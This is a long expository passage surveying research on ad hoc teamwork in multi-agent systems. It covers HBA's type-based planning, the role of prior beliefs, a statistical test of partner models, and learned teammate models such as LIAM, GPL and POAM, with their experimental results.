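Albrecht and Ramamoorthy meant HBA, their algorithm for planning against a list of types, to be faster because it starts with complete models of how its partners might behave. They compared it with JAL, CJAL and WoLF-PHC in level-based foraging, using four types they wrote by hand. The first type goes to the closest item it can see, and the second to the item closest to the centre of all the agents it can see. The third goes to the closest item it can lift alone. The fourth picks the item closest to itself and the other visible agents from those they could all lift together.

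In the main test, the learner and two partners had to collect eight items on a 10 × 10 grid. Each partner either followed one of the four behaviours, with its sight limited to 5, 7 or 9 cells, or ran JAL or CJAL. On average, one partner in five was "defective" and switched behaviour at random every 10 to 30 steps. HBA's list held only the four behaviours with unlimited sight, so none of its types matched a partner exactly. All the algorithms played the same 1,000 games with the same planning budget and a simulator of the grid, and a game counted as a failure if it was unfinished after 1,000 steps.

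HBA finished 83% of the games (a flexibility of 0.83), compared with 74.9% for CJAL, 74.4% for WoLF-PHC and 73.4% for JAL. Its efficiency, or reward per step, was more than twice that of any of the others when it used the product posterior, and more than three times when it used a sum posterior that favours recent actions. Failed games count as zero in this estimate, but HBA's higher completion rate alone would raise its efficiency by only 11 to 13%, so most of the gain came from collecting more reward per step in the games it finished.

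Two smaller tests of the weighting of recent actions used one partner and five items on an 8 × 8 grid. An action's weight fell from 10 for the latest step to zero for actions more than ten steps old. In one test the partner changed type every 10 to 20 steps, and in the other its sight was shorter than that of HBA's types. The weighted sum beat the product posterior in both tests, even when the product used only the last nine steps. With the changing partner, the weighted sum was as efficient as a version of HBA that was always given the partner's current type.

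Six people also played all 1,000 games of the main test in the learner's place. They finished every game and were more efficient than even a version of HBA that knew its partners' true types, so better models of the partners would not have closed the whole gap. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy attributed people's advantage partly to their greater ability to plan ahead.

### Conceptual types

Sometimes a partner behaves like none of the types on the list. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy devised the conceptual type for this case, which learns from the partner's actions during the game. A simple frequency count, like JAL's, cannot predict actions in a state the partner has never been in. A conceptual type contains a guess about which states look alike to the partner, so actions taken in one state can help to predict actions in another.

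The conceptual type predicts the partner's next action from what the partner did in similar past states. The designer supplies a distance d between states, a radius r and a weight for the age of each observation. Each action that the partner took in a past state s′ adds max(0, 1 − d(s, s′)/r), multiplied by its age weight, to the score of the same action in the current state s. Suppose r is 1 and the partner went north in a state at distance 0.2 and east in a state at distance 0.6. If both observations have the same age weight, the scores for north and east are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.4, so the type predicts north with probability 2/3. If no past state lies within the radius, it gives all actions equal probability.

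They tried four distances in the 8 × 8 world, using each as HBA's only model of the partner. The most efficient treated two states as the same if the partner stood in the same cell and the same items remained, regardless of where the learner was. A stricter version, which required identical states, and two versions with graded similarity were less efficient. HBA finished about 86% of the games with each of the four.

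Adding conceptual types to HBA's list of four types did not significantly improve its results in the main test. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy found that partners running JAL and CJAL had learned to act much like two types already on the list, one that goes to the closest item and one that goes to the closest item it can lift alone. The main test therefore had no really unfamiliar partner for the fallback to deal with.

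### How much the first guess matters

HBA also needs a prior for each type. Experimenters usually gave every type the same prior, assuming that a few observations would outweigh it. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2019) tested this assumption on the same 78 two-player games. Albrecht did the work while visiting the Masdar Institute, and the three published it as a conference paper in 2015 before posting it online in 2019.

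In each play, HBA had a list of ten types, one of which was always its opponent's true type. Programs generated the types for each game. Some were agents that lead or follow an agreed sequence of moves, and others were decision trees or small neural networks produced by artificial evolution. According to Albrecht's Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Utilising Policy Types for Effective Ad Hoc Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (2015), a play lasted 100 rounds when the opponent was one of these generated types and 10,000 rounds when it was one of two simple learners that counted HBA's actions.

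The researchers compared ten priors. One was uniform, and another gave almost all the probability to a random half of the types. Four "value priors" favoured types according to the results HBA's best reply to them would produce over the first five rounds. These results were measured by HBA's payoff (the utility prior), the opponent's payoff (the Stackelberg prior), or the sum or product of the two payoffs. Each prior was proportional to its measure raised to the tenth power, which magnifies small differences. If HBA could earn 20 points against one of two types and 15 against the other, the utility prior would give them probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. The last four priors used the same measures but minimised the largest expected loss from planning for one type while facing another.

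Different priors often led to significantly different payoffs over the whole game, against every class of opponent. Albrecht and colleagues plotted these differences for each setting but gave no single figure for their size, so the study is stronger evidence that priors matter than of the size of their effect. The result is surprising because HBA often identified its opponent within three to five rounds, and in most cases within twenty. But its first actions had already influenced the opponent by then. For example, one of the generated types punishes any departure from the agreed sequence for the rest of the game, so identifying it after the first departure does not prevent the punishment.

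Planning further ahead can either weaken or strengthen the prior's effect on HBA. If HBA plans far enough ahead, it can recover from a poor opening, so the prior matters less. A smaller increase in planning depth can make the prior matter more. Suppose two types behave identically for two rounds and then differ. HBA will open the same way whatever its prior if it plans one round ahead, but its opening will depend on the prior if it plans three rounds ahead. Many practical systems would fall in this intermediate range because deep planning is so slow.

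The priors also had consistent effects. The utility prior tended to raise HBA's own payoff, and the Stackelberg prior tended to raise the opponent's payoff, welfare and fairness. The random prior had no consistent effect, so the gain did not come simply from giving more probability to fewer types. The researchers compare this to optimism, because HBA starts by acting as if its partner were a promising one and soon corrects its beliefs if the partner is different. They therefore suggest that a program could compute the prior automatically. This advice depends on the true type being on HBA's list, as it always was in these tests. Otherwise, HBA may never correct its initial optimism.

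### Parameters inside a type

A behaviour such as "go to the closest visible item" depends on how far the agent can see. To allow for twenty sight distances, a designer needs twenty copies of the type, and HBA must run them all at every step. In *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, Albrecht and Stone (2017) let each type have unknown continuous parameters and estimated them during the game. This work continued the Edinburgh research but was done at Texas.

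Their method keeps one estimate of each type's parameters. After every observed action, it selects some types, revises their estimates and then updates the belief in all types as usual. If a type has a memory that depends on its parameters, the method may have to rebuild that memory from the start of the game.

Revising every type is the safe choice but the slowest. Albrecht and Stone tried two ways of picking a single type to revise. The first draws a type at random according to the current belief, so likely types are revised most often. The second treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a type's reward is how far its estimate moved at the last revision. A standard bandit algorithm then balances choosing types with large recent movements against choosing types it has rarely tried.

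They also compared three ways of revising an estimate. Gradient ascent adjusts it to make the latest action more probable, and keeps nothing from earlier steps. Approximate Bayesian updating keeps a belief over each parameter's possible values, represented as a polynomial. Global optimisation searches for the parameter values that together best fit the entire history.

The test used a new version of foraging in which the whole team receives a reward of 1 for each item and partners see only part of the grid. Four types shared one template: two leaders that chose their own items, and two followers that tried to work out where another agent was going. The unknown parameters were the partner's skill level, view radius and view angle. HBA's list of types always contained the true one. With the true type's parameters set correctly, the learner finished 98% of 500 games with one partner and 79%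 of 500 larger games with two. With random parameters that never changed, it finished 71% and 41%. Wrong parameters often trapped it in an endless cycle of useless actions, a problem Albrecht and Ramamoorthy had called a critical list.

All three estimation methods fell between these two extremes. Agents using global optimisation finished the most games, and those using gradient ascent finished the fewest. Revising one type per step worked about as well as revising all four and took about a quarter of the time. The gambling-machine rule usually beat selection by belief, which tended to settle too early on a few types. An update took about 0.03 seconds with gradient ascent, 0.05 seconds with the Bayesian method and 1 second with global optimisation.

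The learner's beliefs about types were much less impressive. By the end of the smaller games, it gave the true type an average probability of 0.975 with correct parameters, 0.48 with global optimisation, 0.40 with Bayesian updating and 0.31 with random parameters. Yet every method ended, on average, with more than 0.9 probability on a single type, so the learner was often almost certain of the wrong one.

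The Kalai and Lehrer theorem no longer rules out such errors, because it assumes a fixed list of types and each new estimate in effect changes the list. Keeping a full probability distribution over the parameter would not restore the guarantee. In Albrecht and Stone's example, a partner takes action 1 with a fixed probability δ, and the learner's belief about δ is spread continuously between 0 and 1. In the long run, action 1 will certainly make up a fraction δ of the partner's actions, but the learner gives zero probability to any single exact fraction. This violates absolute continuity, under which a learner cannot give zero probability to something that is certain to happen. Losing the guarantee matters less in practice than it may seem, since the Bayesian and global methods would still converge on δ in this example. Some game theorists also consider absolute continuity stronger than an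 application needs, because it secures correct predictions of the entire infinite future.

### Testing whether a model is right

An agent that can be almost certain of the wrong type needs another way to find out that its model is wrong. *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2019; also a 2015 conference paper) presents a statistical test that runs during the game. The null hypothesis is that the partner behaves exactly as the model specifies. The model can be a single type or, as Albrecht and colleagues note in their journal article, the average of all the types weighted by the current belief.

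The test needs a score z that measures how well a sequence of actions fits the model's predictions. One of their scores divides the predicted probability of each action by that of the most likely action at the same step, then averages the results. In one example, the partner's first five actions had predicted probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, while the most likely actions had 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. This gives a score of about 0.47, whereas a partner that really followed the model would score about 0.81 on average. The test must determine whether chance could easily produce such a gap.

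1. At each step, the learner records the partner's action and also draws a simulated action from the model, given the real history. After t steps it has a real sequence a and a simulated sequence â.
2. It computes the test statistic T = (1/t) Σ [z(a^τ) − z(â^τ)], where a^τ and â^τ are the first τ actions of each sequence and the sum runs from τ = 1 to t.
3. It draws N more simulated sequences and puts each in place of a in the formula. The resulting values show how much T varies when the model is right.
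4. It fits a skew-normal curve f to these values. This is a bell curve that can lean to one side, as the distribution of T often does early in a game.
5. It divides the height of the curve at the real T by the height at its peak, and rejects the model if this ratio, which serves as the p-value, is below 0.01.

A conventional p-value is an area under the tail of the curve, which is awkward to compute for this distribution. The ratio is stricter, since for a normal distribution it falls below 0.01 only about three standard deviations from the mean, where the conventional p-value is roughly 0.002.

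No single score is enough, so Albrecht and Ramamoorthy let the test combine several by adding up their weighted differences in step 2. When the partner always goes right but the learner is convinced that it goes left or right with equal probability, the score above is 1 for any sequence of moves, because both moves are always equally likely under the model. That score therefore can't be used to detect the error. Another of their scores compares how often the partner took each action with how often the model predicted it. It is 0.5 here, but would be nearly 1 for a correct model.

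The asymptotic guarantee is that, if the scores are bounded and the model keeps some randomness, the variation in T approaches a normal distribution, which the skew-normal family includes. The proof treats the terms of the sum as independent, which is questionable because, for example, the terms for steps 99 and 100 use almost the same actions. For scores that average over separate steps, the same conclusion follows from a different argument. The result does not ensure that the test will ever reject a wrong model.

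In the first experiments, behaviours were random sequences of action probabilities that did not respond to the other player. The researchers simulated 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, half of them with a correct model, and measured accuracy as the share of steps at which the learner judged the model correctly. With suitable scores, accuracy was often close to 100%, even with 20 possible actions. With the frequency score alone, the learner almost always failed to reject wrong models, because the random behaviours have similar frequencies in the long run. Fifty simulated sequences were enough, and ten gave an average accuracy of about 90%. Each step took under a millisecond, or under ten milliseconds when the learner refitted the curve.

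The test was less accurate with adaptive partners, which the researchers took from the generated types in the study of priors. It usually accepted correct models but failed to reject many wrong ones. The test relies only on observed play, so it cannot detect an error about how the partner would respond to something the learner never does. For example, a learner that always cooperates will never find out that its partner punishes defection. When the learner acted at random, the test rejected many more wrong models, especially among the decision trees, but random actions can lead to poor results in a real task.

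### Small games and familiar partners

The largest world in these experiments was a 15 × 15 grid with three agents. Albrecht and colleagues say larger worlds are difficult because exact planning requires a lot of computation and the number of plausible types can grow dramatically with the size of the problem. The learner must compute every type's prediction at every step. Giving types adjustable parameters reduces the number of types needed, but the designer still has to know which parameters matter.

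The choice of partners is a more serious limitation. In the foraging experiments, the same researchers wrote both the learner's list of types and most of the partners' behaviours, so even a "wrong" type differed from the partner's actual behaviour mainly in how far it could see. In the 2017 experiment, every partner behaved as one of the four types on the learner's list. Such tests can fairly compare two ways of using a good list, but they give little indication of how well HBA would work with a robot whose programmers had thought about the task differently.

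## Simulation experiments with learned models and changing teams

HBA can only choose among behaviours that someone wrote, generated or extracted before the game began. From about 2020, members of the Edinburgh group replaced this fixed set with neural networks that learn to predict other agents. A neural network computes its output using many adjustable numbers, which training changes in small steps to reduce a measure of error called the loss. These networks produce an embedding, a short list of numbers that summarises what the learner has observed of its partner so far. The designer does not decide what each number means. Partners that behave alike tend to receive similar embeddings, so a stranger whose behaviour lies between that of two familiar partners may receive an embedding between theirs.

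The embedding serves the same purpose as HBA's posterior over types but lacks its convergence guarantees, because those theorems concern Bayesian beliefs about a fixed list of types. The designer's choices still matter, since the designer picks the partners that the network trains with instead of writing the types.

### Modelling a partner from the learner's own observations

HBA also needs to see every state and action. Georgios Papoudakis and Albrecht (2020) gave the example of poker, where players cannot see each other's cards but can infer from a growing pot that an opponent either holds a strong hand or is bluffing. Their paper, *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems*, examined whether a network could make this kind of inference. In a variational autoencoder, an encoder turns its input into a probability distribution over embeddings, and a decoder uses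 a sample from that distribution to reconstruct target data. A penalty keeps the distribution close to a standard bell curve.

They built two versions. In OMDDPG, the encoder takes in the other agents' observations and actions, even after training. In SMA2C, it takes in only the learner's own observations, actions and rewards, and an end-of-episode signal. Both decoders learn to predict the other agents' actions. The learner's policy receives the embedding with its usual observation, so it can act differently with different partners.

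Papoudakis and Albrecht tested both methods in four small simulated worlds, with ten pretrained "opponents" in each, a term they also used for teammates. The learner trained with five of them and met the other five only in testing. OMDDPG earned more reward than SMA2C with the familiar opponents in all four worlds. It did poorly with the unfamiliar ones in the two worlds that depended on communication, as did an earlier method by Aditya Grover and colleagues that also needs the opponents' data. OMDDPG and the earlier method had overfitted, learning details of the training opponents that did not carry over to others. SMA2C earned more reward than the earlier method in over half of the comparisons, although it had less information.

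The study also measured how much information each embedding contained about which of the five training opponents was present. The maximum is ln 5, or about 1.61. At the end of an episode in one of the communication worlds, the measure was 1.20 for the earlier method, 0.86 for OMDDPG and 0.70 for SMA2C. The methods ranked differently by return. A learner may not need to identify its opponent exactly, as long as it has the information relevant to its next action.

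*Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2020) developed this idea into Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM). At the start of each episode, the other agents receive one of a fixed set of policies at random, and the learner never finds out which.

1. At each step t, a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, takes in the learner's latest observation and previous action. This is the encoder, and its output is the embedding zₜ.
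2. During training, a decoder uses zₜ to reconstruct what the other agent observed and to give a probability for each action it might have taken.
3. The learner's policy receives its own observation and zₜ, and improves by ordinary reinforcement learning.
4. After training, the decoder is no longer necessary. The learner keeps the encoder and the policy, which need only its own observations and actions.

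The encoder and decoder minimise

L = (1/H) Σₜ [(fᵒ(zₜ) − oₜ)² − log fᵃ(aₜ | zₜ)]

where H is the number of steps, oₜ and aₜ are the other agent's true observation and action, fᵒ is the reconstructed observation, and fᵃ is the predicted probability of the action. If the decoder gave the true action a probability of 0.8, the second term adds 0.22 to the loss. If it gave 0.1, the term adds 2.30. The first term forces the embedding to include things that only the other agent can see. Reinforcement learning does not change the encoder, so the loss alone determines what the embedding contains.

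#### Three tasks

The clearest test of LIAM is a game called double speaker-listener. Two agents and three coloured landmarks are placed at random, and each agent must reach the landmark of its own colour. Neither agent can see its own colour, but each sees the other's and can send messages about it. Different partners use different codes, so the same message can mean red from one partner and blue from another. The agents share a reward that rises as they get closer to the right landmarks.

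The second task was level-based foraging on a 20 × 20 grid with one partner and four items. The learner saw only four cells in each direction, while its partner saw the whole grid. In the third task, the learner was prey with a limited view, chased by three predators that saw everything. The learner lost a point if two or more predators caught it together and gained a point if only one caught it.

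Each task had ten fixed policies for the other agents. In foraging, four were the hand-written behaviours from Albrecht and Stone's experiment and six came from reinforcement learning. Each policy depended only on the agent's current observation. In this respect, the policies were simpler than HBA's types, which can respond to the whole history.

Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with five alternatives that used the same reinforcement learning algorithm. The first, intended as an upper limit, had access to the other agents' observations and actions throughout. The second, intended as a lower limit, had a policy with memory but no agent model. The third learned to predict its own next observation and reward, the fourth learned to identify which of the ten policies it faced, and the fifth learned to match its own history with the other agent's history from the same episode.

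LIAM's average return over five training runs per method was closer to the upper limit than to the lower one in all three tasks. The paper gives the returns only as plots. Identifying the partner's policy worked almost as well as LIAM in the speaker-listener game, where the ten partners had clearly different codes, but less well in the other tasks, where the network could not distinguish the policies. When the researchers combined message codes with ways of moving to create 100 speaker-listener partners, LIAM's lead grew considerably. This supports the earlier study's finding that identifying a partner is not the same as learning what is useful about it.

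In one recorded episode, the learner was red, and the decoder at first gave all three colours a score of about 0.3. By step 7 blue scored highest, and the learner set off towards the blue landmark. It kept sending different messages and observing how its partner moved in response. After step 10 red scored highest, and the learner turned round. Over many episodes, LIAM reconstructed the learner's colour and predicted the partner's action with more than 90% accuracy after ten steps. It predicted actions less accurately in the other two tasks, where the other agents were often out of view.

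The researchers then removed parts of LIAM, again in the speaker-listener game. Returns fell significantly when the decoder reconstructed only the partner's observations or only its actions, and when the encoder received only the learner's observations or only its actions. The learner's own actions matter because a partner's movement is hard to interpret without knowing which message prompted it. The version that reconstructed the learner's own data instead of the partner's performed worst, which suggests that the gain came from reconstructing the partner's data and not simply from adding a prediction task. A variational version, closer to the earlier method, did worse than the full model, and the researchers thought its penalty restricted the embedding too much.

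Ahmed and colleagues described LIAM as robust under significant partial observability. That is fair for missing information, but the main tests used the same ten policies as the training, so they do not show how well LIAM works with unfamiliar partners. Training also requires the partners' private observations, which a rival manufacturer may not provide. If a partner's actions never affect what the learner observes, LIAM cannot learn anything about that partner, and the embedding just describes an average one.

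### Teams that change size

LIAM's decoder has a fixed number of outputs, so the number of agents must stay the same. In an open team, members may join or leave without notice. A rescue robot might work with two others, lose one to a flat battery and then meet three more. The changing team size is a technical problem as well as a strategic one, because an ordinary network takes an input of fixed length, and a description of five robots is longer than a description of two.

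Rahman, Höpner and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning*, extended the stochastic Bayesian game to teams whose members change. In this version, the transition function determines the next state, which agents are present and their types. An agent keeps its type until it leaves. Arrasy Rahman, Filippos Christianos and Albrecht were at Edinburgh, and Niklas Höpner was at the University of Amsterdam.

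Their algorithm, Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL), has three parts. The first is a recurrent network that keeps a type vector for each agent present, adding one when an agent arrives and deleting it when the agent leaves. The second is an agent model that predicts each teammate's next action. This model is a graph neural network, which treats the agents as points joined by lines and passes information along the lines, so it works with any number of agents. The third part estimates the joint value, the learner's expected return for each combination of all agents' actions.

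#### Splitting up the joint value

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the team. GPL therefore assumes that the joint value is a sum of terms for single agents and pairs of agents:

Q(s, a) = Σⱼ Qⱼ(aⱼ | s) + Σⱼ,ₖ Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ | s)

Here s is the state, a is the joint action, and each pair j, k counts once. Qⱼ is agent j's individual contribution to the learner's return, and Qⱼₖ is the contribution from agents j and k's combination of actions. The same two small networks compute these terms for all agents, using their type vectors.

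The learner does not know what its teammates are about to do, so it averages the joint value over their predicted actions. For learner i, the value of action aᵢ is

Q̄(s, aᵢ) = Qᵢ(aᵢ | s) + Σⱼ Σ_aⱼ [Qⱼ(aⱼ | s) + Qᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ | s)] · q(aⱼ | s) + Σⱼ,ₖ Σ_aⱼ,aₖ Qⱼₖ(aⱼ, aₖ | s) · q(aⱼ | s) · q(aₖ | s)

where q(aⱼ | s) is the predicted probability of teammate j's action, and j and k now range over the teammates only.

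Suppose the agent model predicts that the learner's only teammate will go left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. The learner earns 1 if it goes the same way as the teammate and nothing otherwise. The individual terms are zero, and the pair term is 1 when the actions match and 0 when they differ. Going left is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and going right is worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the learner goes left. HBA would do the same calculation but get the 0.8 by averaging over the types on its list.

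The formula reduces computation more in bigger teams. A forager has six possible actions, so a learner with four teammates would have to consider 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations of their actions for each of its own, while the formula needs 265 terms. With nine teammates, there are about ten million combinations, and the formula needs 1,405 terms.

Many of these terms do not contain aᵢ, so they add the same amount to the value of each of the learner's actions and cannot affect its immediate choice. They are still useful in training, when GPL adjusts the joint value of the actions everyone took towards r + γ · max Q̄(s′, aᵢ′), the reward plus the discounted value of the learner's best next action. If two teammates earn a reward while the learner wanders about, their terms can account for it. A standard algorithm that only estimates the value of the learner's own actions would attribute the reward to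 the learner's wandering.

The agent model trains separately on the teammates' observed actions. Rahman and colleagues tested two versions of the algorithm. GPL-Q normally takes the action with the highest value, while GPL-SPI chooses at random but favours actions with higher values.

#### Larger teams than in training

The experiments used three fully observable environments. The first was level-based foraging with three items on an 8 × 8 grid. In Wolfpack, hunters on a 10 × 10 grid chase prey trained with a learning algorithm to escape. At least two hunters must stand next to the prey to catch it. Each then earns a reward of twice the number of hunters in the pack, while a hunter that approaches the prey alone loses 0.5. In FortAttack, the learner and its fellow defenders shoot at attackers trying to reach a fort. The reward is 10 for holding the fort and −10 for losing it. The learner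 also gains 3 for each attacker it shoots and loses 3 if an attacker shoots it.

Teammates in the first two worlds left after a random time and returned later, possibly as a different type. In FortAttack, agents left when they were shot. Teams had at most three members during training and five during testing, and the same limits applied to the attackers. Teammates followed hand-written rules or policies learned through reinforcement learning. For example, the hunters included one that moved at random, several that headed straight for the closest prey, and some that waited for other hunters before closing in.

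Four of the comparison methods isolated parts of GPL. QL is Q-learning, which estimates the value of the learner's own actions, and GNN does the same with a graph network. QL-AM and GNN-AM also receive the agent model's predictions, but as extra inputs instead of as weights in an average. MADDPG and DGN train a whole team together, and the experimenters then placed one member with agents it had not trained with. The table gives average test returns over eight training runs.

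| | Foraging | Wolfpack | FortAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPL-Q | 2.32 | 36.36 | 14.20 |
| GPL-SPI | 2.40 | 37.61 | 16.82 |
| QL | 1.41 | 20.57 | −3.51 |
| QL-AM | 1.22 | 14.24 | −3.51 |
| GNN | 2.07 | 8.88 | 7.01 |
| GNN-AM | 1.80 | 30.87 | 8.12 |
| DGN | 0.64 | 2.18 | −5.98 |
| MADDPG | 0.91 | 19.20 | −4.83 |

The two versions of GPL had the highest average returns in every world. In FortAttack, GPL-SPI earned about twice as much as the best alternative, and in Wolfpack about 22% more. The lead was smallest in foraging, where GPL-Q's advantage over GNN was not statistically significant. Adding predictions as inputs more than tripled GNN's return in Wolfpack but lowered it in foraging, and it never helped QL. The benefit of predictions therefore seems to depend on how the learner uses them. DGN and MADDPG did much better with the partners they had trained with than with new ones, like the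 corridor robots that learned to pass on different sides.

Rahman and colleagues investigated why GPL outperformed the simpler methods in FortAttack. During training, GPL's return was strongly correlated (0.85) with the value of the pair term for a defender shooting at an attacker within range. Because all the defenders share the network that computes this term, GPL can learn that shooting is valuable by observing its teammates. With the simpler methods, the learning agent has to hit an attacker itself, which it rarely manages before it is trained. A correlation cannot establish this explanation, but a later analysis supports it by showing that the simpler methods did not learn to assign a higher value to situations in which a defender had an attacker within range.

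The test shows that GPL can handle larger teams, but the teammates were of the same kinds as in training. GPL also assumes that the value of a joint action is a sum of terms for individual agents and pairs of agents. Such a sum cannot exactly represent the reward when three level-1 foragers must all load a level-3 item at once. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can lower returns in some tasks.

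### Teammates out of sight

GPL requires the learner to observe the whole environment, which a robot in a collapsed building cannot do. When a teammate disappears from view, it may have left the team or may be working behind a wall. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2023) extends GPL to such cases. The learner has to infer which agents are on the team, where they are, their types and their most recent actions.

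By Bayes' rule, the new belief in any combination of these facts is proportional to the old belief multiplied by the probability of the teammates' actions, the probability that those actions led to the new situation, and the probability of the learner's observation in that situation. The exact calculation is usually impossible, so the researchers tried three approximations.

PF-GPL uses a particle filter, which keeps several complete guesses about the hidden facts and gives more weight to those that fit the observations. AE-GPL uses an autoencoder similar to LIAM's and keeps a single embedding. VAE-GPL keeps a probability distribution over embeddings, as in Papoudakis and Albrecht's study. All three train with access to the full state and the teammates' actions, but after training they use only the learner's own observations and actions.

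They tested these methods in restricted-view versions of foraging and Wolfpack and in a new navigation task, where agents on a 12 × 12 grid earn 1 when they cover two destinations at the same time. The learner sees only the 5 × 5 area around it and loses 0.2 if it arrives at one destination while the other is empty. If guesses with 70% of the total weight place a teammate at the far destination, entering the near one has an expected reward of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.64 on that step.

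The particle filter did worst, although it represents uncertainty explicitly. Its returns improved with more particles in foraging and Wolfpack, but in the navigation task they were almost zero even with ten. The researchers suggest that it has too many networks to train and needs more particles and more training. AE-GPL, VAE-GPL and DVRL all did well in all three tasks during training. DVRL is an existing single-agent method that infers hidden states but does not model its teammates.

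A further test introduced kinds of teammates not present in training. The table gives average returns with 95% confidence bounds. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used here without memory, and GPL-Q is the original algorithm given only the restricted view.

| | Foraging | Wolfpack | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-GPL | 0.80 ± 0.08 | 23.32 ± 3.48 | 0.17 ± 0.15 |
| AE-GPL | 0.76 ± 0.05 | 23.78 ± 1.69 | 0.24 ± 0.10 |
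| GPL-Q | 0.77 ± 0.10 | 21.28 ± 1.58 | 0.07 ± 0.13 |
| PF-GPL, ten particles | 0.61 ± 0.10 | 18.12 ± 2.38 | 0.02 ± 0.03 |
| DVRL | 0.07 ± 0.05 | 19.29 ± 0.96 | −0.11 ± 0.09 |
| PPO | 0.03 ± 0.03 | 18.43 ± 0.89 | −0.24 ± 0.12 |

In foraging, DVRL and PPO could compete with the other methods when teammates were familiar, but earned almost nothing with new ones. This is the best evidence in the GPL experiments that modelling teammates helps an agent work with new teammates. The evidence that inferring the hidden state helps is weaker, because the original GPL-Q did nearly as well as the new methods in foraging and its bounds overlap with theirs in all three tasks.

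The best methods also struggled with new kinds of teammates. In the navigation task, the highest average was 0.96 in larger teams with familiar kinds of teammates, but 0.24 with new kinds. Team size may explain part of this difference, since a larger team can cover two destinations more easily.

The researchers also checked what each method had inferred, using one recorded episode per task. Accurate predictions of the teammates' actions coincided with high returns. Accurate estimates of the hidden state also helped, especially in navigation. The particle filter was best at identifying which teammates existed, but this mattered least. One episode per task is a small sample, but the result fits GPL's formula, in which the predicted actions directly determine the value of each choice.

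### Fixed partners and millions of steps

In all these experiments, the partners were programs with fixed policies. Such a partner can respond to the learner, as a hunter does when it waits for others to join it, but it always responds in the same way. The experiments therefore did not include the non-stationarity that learning partners cause. HBA's early tests did include learning partners, so the later experiments were easier in this respect.

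Rahman and colleagues list changing teammates among the problems for later work. They suggest that the learner check whether a teammate fits any known type, and cite Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's 2015 statistical test. *Shapley Machine* (2025), a paper on teams with several learners, cites an existing framework called interactive Bayesian reinforcement learning, which addresses teammates whose policies change within an episode.

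The amount of practice required is another obstacle. LIAM trained for 40 million steps in the speaker-listener game and 10 million in each of the other tasks. GPL needed 6.4 million steps in foraging and in Wolfpack, and 16 million in FortAttack. At one step per second, 6.4 million steps would take 74 days without a break, so no human partner could provide that much practice. Simulated partners can, but how well they prepare the learner depends on how realistic the simulation is. How to choose good training partners became a separate research topic.

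Prior knowledge can replace some of this practice. *Leveraging Large Language Model for Heterogeneous Ad Hoc Teamwork Collaboration* (2024) criticises most work in the field for relying on data-driven methods that need a lot of computation and are hard to interpret. It points to an alternative that combines commonsense knowledge, written as logical rules, with models of other agents learned from a few examples. The logic is non-monotonic, so a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. For example, a robot might assume by default that a teammate walking towards a beam will help to lift it, then drop that assumption if it sees that the teammate's gripper is broken. The robot can also give the rule as a reason for its choice, which is difficult with an embedding. But someone has to write the rules, which is some of the work that learned models were meant to avoid.

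### Several learners in one team

Ad hoc teamwork is defined with one agent under the designer's control, but a company that sends three rescue robots to an earthquake controls all three, and they must work with other companies' machines. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues studied this case in *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024). The work comes from the University of Texas at Austin, Sony AI and the company SparkCognition, not from Edinburgh, but its co-authors include Stone, as well as Rahman, who had moved to Austin. In each episode, the experimenter draws a random team with at least one controlled agent and fills the remaining places from a pool of uncontrolled agents. This setup includes both ordinary ad hoc teamwork, where exactly one agent is controlled, and ordinary team training, where all of them are.

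Wang and colleagues use a small game to show why training one good ad hoc teammate and copying it can fail. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. The uncontrolled agents choose 1 with probability 1/3.

When only one agent is controlled, its choice does not affect the team's chance of winning. If it chooses 1, the team wins when both others choose 0, which has probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. If it chooses 0, the team wins when exactly one of the others chooses 1, which has probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Training therefore favours no particular policy.

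If two copies of this agent play with one uncontrolled agent, and each copy chooses 1 with probability p, the team wins with probability (1 − p)(1 + 3p)/3. This is highest at p = 1/3, where it is again 4/9. But training with one controlled agent could have produced any p, including p = 1, in which case both copies always choose 1 and the team never wins. If the designer instead has one agent always choose 0 and the other always choose 1, the team wins whenever the uncontrolled agent chooses 0, which happens with probability 2/3. The gain comes from giving the two agents different roles, which training with a single controlled agent does not encourage.

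The proposed algorithm, POAM, combines ideas from LIAM and team training. An encoder turns each controlled agent's history into an embedding of the whole team, and decoders reconstruct the other agents' observations and actions during training. All controlled agents share one policy network, so they can take different roles only if their inputs differ. The network that estimates expected returns also trains on the uncontrolled agents' experience, which helps early in training, when those agents are usually more competent than the controlled ones.

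The experiments used simple particle worlds and battles from the video game StarCraft II. Wang and colleagues produced the uncontrolled agents by training teams with five different algorithms, and checked that the teams had learned incompatible conventions. POAM usually learned faster and reached higher returns than the alternatives, and its agent model improved results with teammates that were not used in training. The controlled agents were all alike and could not communicate, so the tests do not cover a mixed fleet of drones and ground robots, or robots that share a radio channel.

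When several agents learn together, it is hard to tell which of them earned the team's reward. *Shapley Machine* applies the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory, to such teams. The rule gives each agent the average amount it adds over all the orders in which the team could have assembled. Suppose foragers of levels 1, 1 and 2 load an item of level 3 and earn a reward of 3. The two level-1 agents cannot load the item without the level-2 agent, so the level-2 agent adds 3 when it arrives second or last and nothing when it arrives first. Its share is therefore 2, and the others get 0.5 each. GPL also divides a return into terms, but it fits them to predict what one learner will receive, not to share a reward fairly.

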